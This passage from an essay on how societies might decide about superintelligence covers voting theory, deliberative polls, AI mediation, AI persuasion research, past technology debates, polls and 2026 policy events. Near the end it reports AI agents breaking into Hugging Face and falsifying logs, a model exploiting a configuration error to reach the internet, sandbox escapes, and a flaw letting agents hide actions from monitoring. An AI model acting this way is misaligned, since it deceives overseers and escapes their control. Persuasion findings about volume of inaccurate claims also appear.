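The most important kind of structure is single-peakedness. The options can be placed on a line from least AI to most, in the order B, T, S. A ranking is single-peaked on this line if the person likes options less the further they are from the favourite, in either direction. All three rankings in the table are single-peaked, but the ranking S, B, T is not, because it puts B above T even though B is further from S.

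Reordering the options on the line wouldn't help. With three options, a ranking fails when it puts the middle option last. In the circle, each option is last in one group's ranking, so some group's ranking fails whichever option is in the middle.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if all rankings are single-peaked on the same line, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. The median voter is the person in the middle when voters line up in order of their favourite options. The median voter's favourite beats any option to its right because the median voter and everyone to their left vote for it, and together they are more than half of the voters. The same argument works for options to its left.

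The option that wins every head-to-head vote need not be the first choice of many voters. Suppose 40% of voters put B first, 25% put T first and 35% put S first, and all their rankings are single-peaked, with T between B and S. If everyone votes only for their favourite, B wins. But the median voter favours T, which would beat B by 60% to 40% and S by 65% to 35%.

So when voters place the options along the same line, majority rule tends to choose a compromise, such as limited AI tools. That is attractive if the compromise can last. If it would soon give way to one of the extremes, the vote would not have settled the long-run future.

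*Comments on Sen's restricted preferences and rational choice* (2021) discusses a weaker condition, found by the economist Amartya Sen, that also prevents circles. The condition holds, for example, when nobody thinks T is the best option. Either B or S must then be the first choice of more than half the voters (ignoring ties), and that option wins, so even a completely polarised public can make a coherent choice.

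### What deliberation does to preferences

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons and may change their views before a collective decision. It could prevent circles even if people still disagree about what to do, as long as they come to see the options as lying on the same line. In an energy example from List and colleagues, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still. They can then disagree about how much to pay for clean air and still have single-peaked preferences.

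To test this idea, List and colleagues used Deliberative Polls, a method that co-author James Fishkin began developing in the late 1980s. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning competing experts. They then answer the same interview questions again.

The study covered nine of these polls and thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants, who ranked three to five options. The researchers measured the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on one common line. In the circle of B, T and S, this share is two-thirds, because one line can fit any two of the groups but not all three.

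On average, the share rose by about 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on the three that had received a moderate amount. On the three that had received the most attention, it fell by about half a point.

The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share their property-tax revenue. Half the participants discussed this issue first, and the other half discussed it after the future of the local airport. In both groups, most or all of the rise came in the period that included the tax discussion, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

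Participants didn't generally become more united about what to do, and agreement on the best option fell in nine of the thirteen cases. Learning seems to have mattered more, since the share with single-peaked preferences rose by about 15 percentage points among participants who did best on factual questions at the end, but by only 5 points among the rest.

These results are less encouraging for AI, which probably now gets more attention than Texas electricity policy did. List and colleagues expected little change on prominent issues, because earlier public debate should already have organised people's views. Scores on those issues did start higher. But each issue had only three options, which makes a high score easier to get, and most of the difference disappears after adjusting for this. So the study is only weak evidence that ordinary public debate organises people's views as a weekend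 of careful discussion does.

On the prominent issues, the share of participants with single-peaked preferences fell by about 11 points among the less knowledgeable and rose by 8 among the better informed. This matters because most voters in a national debate will never attend anything like a Deliberative Poll. In 1999, one such poll considered whether Australia should become a republic with a president appointed by parliament. The number of participants who ranked this option first rose from 69 to 209, out of about 330. Australian voters rejected it in a referendum soon afterwards.

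The researchers also could not calculate exact margins of error, because the line that fits the most people can change between the two surveys. Under a simplifying assumption, nine of the thirteen changes were statistically significant.

Preferences can also become orderly through conformity, which is a worse reason than learning. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) simulates agents who adopt the majority view among others with similar rankings.

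Circles became less likely once each agent could copy a wide enough range of others, but fewer distinct opinions survived. Rafiee Rad and Roy's *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* also uses simulations to argue that the usual view of deliberation as a cure for circles needs qualifying.

People may also disagree about which line to use. One person might arrange AI policies by how capable they let machines become. Another might care most about how widely power is spread, and think that limited tools would leave power with a handful of companies. The ranking S, B, T is orderly on the second person's line. To share a line, the two would have to agree on what matters most, which may be nearly as hard as agreeing on a policy.

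Deliberation can still change minds on prominent issues. In 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for a Deliberative Poll called "America in One Room". In *Can deliberation save democracy?*, Bzdek (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans moved closer on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals. But results like this depend on how organisers run the event. *Deliberative Distortions?* finds that an event's design affects whether groups become more uniform, more extreme or dominated by some of their members.

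### AI as a mediator

Fishkin describes a "trilemma" between including everyone, giving everyone an equal voice and having people think carefully. An election can achieve the first two and a Deliberative Poll the last two, but achieving all three is hard. Careful consultation can also be slow. A widely praised public effort to redesign how donor kidneys are allocated in the United States took 20 years (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*).

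AI might make deliberation faster and cheaper. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system with a name that refers to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in the UK. It works in four steps:

1. About five people privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
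2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system holds a simulated election among them.
4. The participants criticise the leading statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write new versions.

In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator after receiving training and was promised a bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than an expert.

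Groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average as people moved to a common side. It did not change when participants only read one another's opinions. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

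But people can all endorse a statement without choosing a future. The cautious, moderate and ambitious groups might all accept that AI should benefit everyone and that developers should take safety seriously, and still want B, T and S respectively. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That could be useful, since a shared understanding of the disagreement helps prevent circles, but people would still have to vote.

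Critics in 2025 questioned the goal of optimising for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that this goal may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argued that choosing the training data, target and voting rule builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for.

It is also unclear whether the method would work for a whole society. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking the approval of a very large group could produce short, bland statements. People would also struggle to check whether a summary of a thousand opinions was accurate. One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables in groups of ten, and then combine those groups.

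This would make each step easier to check, but layers can distort the result. If a simple majority decided at every level, 216 people out of 1,000 could prevail, with six at each of six tables in each of six groups. The Habermas Machine might avoid this because it looks for common ground instead of a bare majority, but the proposal still needs testing.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who talked through their views with an AI before a three-person discussion had somewhat better discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI facilitators helped groups divide money among charities. The facilitators didn't significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having them. The facilitators could also influence what the groups decided, so people may prefer a process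 that influences their decisions without their noticing.

Human attention is another limit. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the think tank Demos, describes a trial in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, but only 41 took part in the online deliberation that followed. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. However, *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) finds that AI representatives make worse decisions when they face more opponents, opponents who seem cleverer, or longer arguments.

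### AI as an advocate

Machines that argue at length can also influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with a non-political conversation.

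| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did paid research beforehand and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

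The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

A full-speed AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and a slowed one about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that the other side had made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims.

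In a separate experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p.

These findings weaken the case for using debate to choose a future. If the side with more AI usually wins, and having more AI has nothing to do with being right, debate is no better than tossing a coin. It could be worse if the side with the most money has an interest in the wrong answer.

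If every side has equally good AI, the effects might cancel out and leave voters better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this possibility and add that cheap AI could help small campaigns compete with rich ones. But even with equal access, the companies that build AI could decide which positions it will argue for. Those companies have a large stake in the result of a debate about superintelligence, because a ban would end some of their most ambitious projects.

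Most of the persuasion wore off. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This is reassuring for ordinary politics, where voters can change their minds at the next election, but less so for a permanent decision, because the shift in opinion would only need to last until the decision was made.

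A small shift in opinion can change the result of a vote. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it immediately after talking to an AI. Suppose a country opposes a policy by 52% to 48%, and one in ten opponents has such a conversation just before a referendum. If they respond like the participants, about 2.5% of voters will switch, and the policy will pass with 50.5%.

Voters might respond less outside the experiments. The participants were paid for their attention and talked to strangers, whereas many people listen more to friends. Few voters may want to spend 14 minutes arguing with a machine about policy. On the other hand, the experiments did not show what happens when people talk to persuasive AI every week.

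The experiment with slower AI suggests a partial remedy. The organisers of an assembly could limit how much an AI says and how fast, and check its claims before participants see them. A national campaign would be much harder to control. Even a slowed AI would argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and it could talk to millions of voters at once.

### When everyone agrees and it still happens

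Suppose the debate ends with everyone agreeing that nobody should build superintelligence. Five developers could build it, and each has an independent 90% chance of keeping to the agreement. The chance that all five keep to it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise that chance to 90%, each developer would have to be about 98% reliable. If the 90% applies to each year separately, the chance that all five abstain for five years is about 7%.

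Some options are therefore harder to carry out than others. Both B and T require all five developers to abstain, while S requires only one to go ahead. In the first voting example, T beats every rival, but the society would still have a 41% chance of getting S.

The developers might not act independently. If the same reasons convinced either all of them or none, the chance that they all abstain would be 90%. But it could be below 59% if a rumour that one developer was cheating made the others start too.

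A national law may cover only some of the developers. If it fully binds three of the five and the other two are abroad, the chance that all five abstain rises to 81%. Even if the country's citizens debated the question perfectly, the outcome would still depend on the two developers abroad, who took no part in the debate.

Enforcement can change what developers want to do. The developer in the earlier example values a mutual pause at 3 and racing against a paused rival at 4, so it races if nobody stops it. If inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a developer that races, and being caught is worth 0, then racing against a paused rival is worth 4 × (1 − *p*). This is less than 3 if *p* is above 25%, so inspectors could miss most violations and still make a pause worth keeping.

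But these inspections would not make a pause certain, because a developer that expects its rival to race would still race. Debate and public commitments can help persuade each side that the other will comply, and enforcement makes that belief reasonable. A heavier penalty could make racing unattractive whatever the rival does.

Inspectors would have to catch violations early, because a fine is useless against a developer that already has a superintelligence and can ignore the courts. A body powerful enough to stop every developer might also become hard to remove, so people would have to decide who controls it before they could safely agree to create it.

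### Who gets a say

The median voter depends on who the voters are. Suppose that in the country with the leading developers, 20% of people favour B, 25% favour T and 55% favour S, so the median voter there favours S. If 40% of the world's people favour B, 30% favour T and 30% favour S, the median voter in the world favours T. Both votes could be fair and follow the same rules, yet choose different futures.

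The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public participation in AI governance, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international decisions. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Such assemblies could show governments what people in other countries think, but the governments that host the leading AI developers could still ignore them.

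Future people have even more at stake if the decision is permanent, but nobody can ask them what they want. People today could try to predict their preferences with a system like the Habermas Machine. However, its designers trained it on the judgements of living people in the UK, and future people can't provide such judgements. They also can't correct its predictions, which is one safeguard that Tessler and colleagues suggest for participants.

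The choice may also shape what future people want. After a lasting ban, people might grow up grateful that nobody had built superintelligence. If society builds it, most later minds might be artificial and glad to exist. Each option could win a vote among those it produces, so even a perfect prediction of their opinions might not show which option to choose. Present voters could instead leave as many decisions as possible to later generations, which would count against any option those generations could not reverse.

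AI systems might also deserve a say if they have interests of their own, which is unresolved. One vote per system would be easy to abuse, because a developer could make a million copies before an election. One vote per model would avoid that problem, but developers also shape their models' preferences, so giving models votes could effectively give their developers extra votes.

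## Has public debate redirected technologies, and is it redirecting AI?

No society has yet voted on superintelligence, but people have argued for decades about other technologies that frightened them, and sometimes they held back. The results varied widely across recombinant DNA, human cloning, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. The moratorium on recombinant DNA lasted seven months, while the taboo on cloning people has held for almost thirty years.

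### Four earlier debates

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they did. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for experiments they expected to be more dangerous.

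The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into official guidelines in 1976, but soon began to relax them because the feared harms hadn't appeared. Britain and other countries adopted similar rules, so no major country took the opposite path. The wider public mostly got involved later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a board of residents heard evidence. The board then let the work go ahead with extra precautions. Debate changed how scientists did the research, but neither they nor the residents chose to give it up.

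Human reproductive cloning is the closest thing to a worldwide refusal of a technology. In February 1997, Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Governments, churches and ethics committees were soon debating whether to allow human cloning. President Clinton barred federal funding for it within two weeks, a Council of Europe protocol banned it in 1998, and dozens of countries have since outlawed it. The US Congress never did, because its members disagreed about whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. The same dispute reduced a planned UN treaty to a non-binding declaration in 2005. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

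Debate may deserve only part of the credit for the restraint on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and anyone who tried cloning people would have to expect miscarriages and sick babies. Demand is also tiny, since most infertile couples have better options. But Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, so biology alone probably doesn't explain the restraint.

The argument over genetically modified crops had different results in different regions. It grew in Europe in the late 1990s, soon after "mad cow disease" had damaged trust in food regulators, and involved environmental campaigners, supermarkets, farmers and ministers. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and largely won, but European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially,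 an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is unsafe, and more than half of them soon did so in all or part of their territory. Meanwhile, farmers in the United States and Brazil plant modified varieties on nearly all their soybean fields, and Europe imports soybeans to feed its animals.

In 2003 the British government sponsored something close to a national deliberation on genetically modified crops, with hundreds of public meetings under the name "GM Nation?". Most participants were hostile to the crops, though they had chosen to come and were probably more hostile than the public as a whole. The government still approved a modified maize the next year, with conditions. The manufacturer withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

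German opponents of nuclear power needed much longer to win. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, and the electricity company eventually gave up the project. The movement helped create the Green party, which entered the national government in 1998. Two years later that government agreed with the electricity companies to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010, then changed course after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within four months, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every plant by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last closures until April 2023.

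Fukushima alone can't explain Germany's nuclear phase-out, because France and Britain kept their reactors after the same accident. Germany already had an anti-nuclear party, an earlier phase-out law and a generation of campaigners. France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and China has built dozens of reactors since 2011.

### What made restraint last

These four cases probably overstate how often debate restrains a technology, since people remember them partly for the fights over them. Countries adopted the smartphone, for example, without a national debate. But the differences between the cases are informative, and superintelligence differs from all four in at least one important way.

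| Technology | What refusing costs | Does refusing alone protect a country? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Slower research and later medicines | Partly, since germs cross borders | With difficulty, since an ordinary laboratory is enough |
| Human cloning | Very little | Largely | With difficulty before a birth |
| Modified crops | Somewhat dearer farming | Mostly | Easily, by testing plants |
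| Nuclear power | More use of other fuels | Partly, since fallout crosses borders | Easily |
| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous wealth and military power | No, if another country builds a dangerous one | Partly, since data centres are visible but the work inside them isn't |

Restraint lasted longest where refusing required little sacrifice or people could get most of the benefit another way. Europe refused to grow modified soybeans but still bought them. Germany could replace nuclear power by burning coal, building wind farms and trading electricity with its neighbours. Biologists had no good substitute for recombinant DNA, and they went back to using it as soon as they thought it was safe.

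Some features of AI favour restraint. Like a ban on cloning people in 1997, a ban on superintelligence would not take away a product that people already use. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced systems, and they need data centres that are about as hard to hide as power stations.

However, Germany could close its reactors without France doing the same, while a country that gave up superintelligence would need almost every other country to give it up too. Of the four earlier technologies, only human cloning has been refused nearly worldwide, and hardly anyone wanted it. We would expect this pattern if, as Allan Dafoe argues, competition forces countries to adopt advantageous technologies.

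The earlier decisions were also reversible. Germany, for example, changed its nuclear policy twice within about a year. The four cases are therefore good evidence that debate can delay or reshape a technology, but weak evidence that it can choose a permanent future.

### What people say they want

Tegmark (2017), in *Superintelligence survey*, asked visitors to the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he helped to found, whether they wanted superintelligence and who should control it. They could also pick their favourite of the twelve long-run futures described in his book. The first 14,866 respondents chose to take part, and many were presumably his readers, so their answers can't show what the public wanted, even in 2017.

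Representative polls have mostly covered policies rather than distant futures. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), released by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

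About 64% of respondents opposed developing such AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides this group into 30% who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and 16% had ambiguous views. If the answers are ordered from most to least cautious, the median respondent would wait for proof of safety, so a majority vote among these people would reject both a permanent ban and a race to develop it.

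The Future of Life Institute (2025) emphasised a different result, that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In a press release from the institute, Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". This goes further than the poll, because the other 95% include people who would let companies develop superhuman AI in the normal way and people who weren't sure.

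Some of the questions may also have confused people. 66% of respondents called human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad one. It seems more likely that some of the 23% misread the double negative than that nearly a quarter of Americans don't mind extinction.

Measured support for an AI pause may depend partly on how the question is worded. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently; 68% supported it and 25% opposed it, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The same month, Public First, polling for Politico, asked 2,064 US adults whether AI development should pause or continue. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favored a pause, 31% favored continuing and 22% didn't know.

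Part of this 20-point gap may come from comparing likely voters with all adults. But Public First's question also mentioned the benefits of carrying on, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the poll. The poll found similar opinions in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. In the six countries, 45% to 51% favoured a pause and 31% to 40% wanted to continue.

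Nearly half of Donald Trump's 2024 voters also told Public First that the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. People can consistently support a pause that includes China and oppose one that doesn't. Answers to a question that asks only about "a pause" don't show which kind people support, although the difference could decide whether a law passes.

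Other polls found similar caution. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% held this view. Later that month, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

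Americans also worry more about jobs and hacking than about extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65% saw a high risk to many jobs and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally. Politicians could respond to most of these worries without taking a position on superintelligence.

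### What moved the AI companies?

The Future of Life Institute released its 2025 poll alongside a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories were unusually varied. Fortune (2025) lists Steve Bannon, a political ally of Trump, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the Institute, also lists five Nobel laureates and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

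The statement was purely public argument and bound nobody. It may have made support for a ban more respectable, but the events that visibly changed companies' behavior came the following year.

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. That month, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

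The argument became much louder in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that other researchers supported him. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from existing models low.

Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies let in outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress and work towards global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

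According to Blaze Media, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted the essay. If so, argument did influence a company, but it came mainly from insiders who had technical knowledge and whose employers depended on them. This resembles Asilomar more than the German campaign against nuclear power. The incidents probably made the warnings harder to dismiss. Commercial motives could also have contributed, since a leading company can benefit from limits that stop its rivals from catching up.

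OpenAI's pause later in September more clearly resulted from an incident in which one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October.

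OpenAI decided when to pause training, what to test and when the repairs were good enough. Outsiders could criticise the pause but had no power to extend it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found weaknesses in an earlier review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

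Anthropic announced its own voluntary delay on 30 November. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Amodei postponed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Amodei also called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, a proposal that drew immediate criticism from the industry.

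On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman argued for shared safety standards, so that more careful companies wouldn't fall behind less careful ones. The next day, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos unveiled Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Amazon let anyone download and modify it. The timing was probably a coincidence, but Ergo shows why a delay at one company does little to slow the field. Once people have their own copies of a model, it is hard to take them back, even after a vote to do so.

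### Washington and Beijing

The US government has so far left most of these decisions with the companies. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order and a voluntary accord with six companies. The accord includes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

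Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. These commitments are real steps, but courts cannot enforce them.

Public pressure and the summer's incidents probably explain why the White House acted at all, given that Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Rivalry with China helps to explain why it did so little. Trump wants to keep the American lead and has promised to oppose international rules that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what Trump calls all AI.)

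In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with the backing of several current employees of AI companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The most advanced AI development would have to stop until the department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

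The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably used about twice that much. The pause would also bar developers from fine-tuning covered systems. The permanent ban goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, which allowed for a ban to be lifted. If the 2025 poll is right, about 30% of Americans agree that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. The 68% who liked the bill a year later may have changed their minds or liked the pause enough to accept the rest.

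The November midterm elections improved the bill's prospects. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, wants a pause and a ban to be her party's first priority. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 2 December, and he argued that voters across the country had responded well to campaigns against the advance of AI.

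The election results are weaker evidence for a ban than he suggests. Voters passed about 33 local measures to restrict data centres, but Landes attributes these votes mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Most voters choose a member of Congress for many reasons. The bill also lapses when the old Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If Trump vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

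Still, as in the German case, an accident gave an existing movement more attention, and politicians who agreed with it then gained power. German campaigners took about 25 years to get from the protests at Wyhl to a phase-out agreement, and superintelligence might arrive much sooner.

After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one is about "super intelligence" and the Chinese one is about AI.

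The need to handle incidents is a good explanation for the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such events. Rivalry explains why the agreement goes no further. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the agreement might already be close to the most that current relations allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

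Trump and Xi Jinping went slightly further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's news agency described Xi's position more generally, as a wish to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two countries were still competing over the hardware they would need to limit together.

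### Citizens' assemblies on AI

The public would not have chosen most of the people who made these decisions. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans in 2025 who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists, followed by technology companies. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that most Americans want action on AI but disagree about who should take it, and have little trust in either the federal government or technology executives.

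A citizens' assembly is one possible answer. Like a Deliberative Poll, it gives a random sample of the public time to study an issue, but it ends with joint recommendations instead of a survey. French-speaking Switzerland held one on AI in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens produced 20 proposals, with a survey of 734 residents as background. A university centre organised the assembly, so no government had to follow its proposals.

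Ireland might give such an assembly more influence, because a citizens' assembly there recommended more liberal abortion laws in 2017 and voters approved the change in a referendum the following year. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists an assembly on AI among the committee's 85 recommendations. But in June 2026 the committee's vice-chair was still urging the government to set one up, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Britain, a report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly.

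National citizens' assemblies can advise on schools, hospitals and local data centres, but Ireland and Switzerland can't determine how fast American and Chinese companies advance AI. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, therefore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence could make its advice more trustworthy. But the residents' board in Cambridge had influence in 1976 because the city council could stop experiments within its borders, and no one with that kind of power over the leading developers has backed a citizens' assembly on AI.

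## Is there a stable position between building superintelligence and refusing it?

Many Americans tell pollsters that they want something between a race to superintelligence and a permanent ban. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected this middle ground to disappear as nearly everyone joined one of two sides, which would then fight the deadliest war in history.

De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would learn to use them in brainlike ways. The central question in global politics would then be whether people or machines should be the dominant species. He called for a world conference on the "artilect debate", using "artilect" (artificial intellect) to mean a machine vastly more intelligent than any person.

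### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

By 2001 de Garis, who was leading a project in Brussels to build an artificial brain, had named the two sides of the debate. Cosmists want to build artilects, his term for superintelligent machines, and Terrans want to forbid them. His 2008 conference paper *The Artilect War* introduced a third group, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

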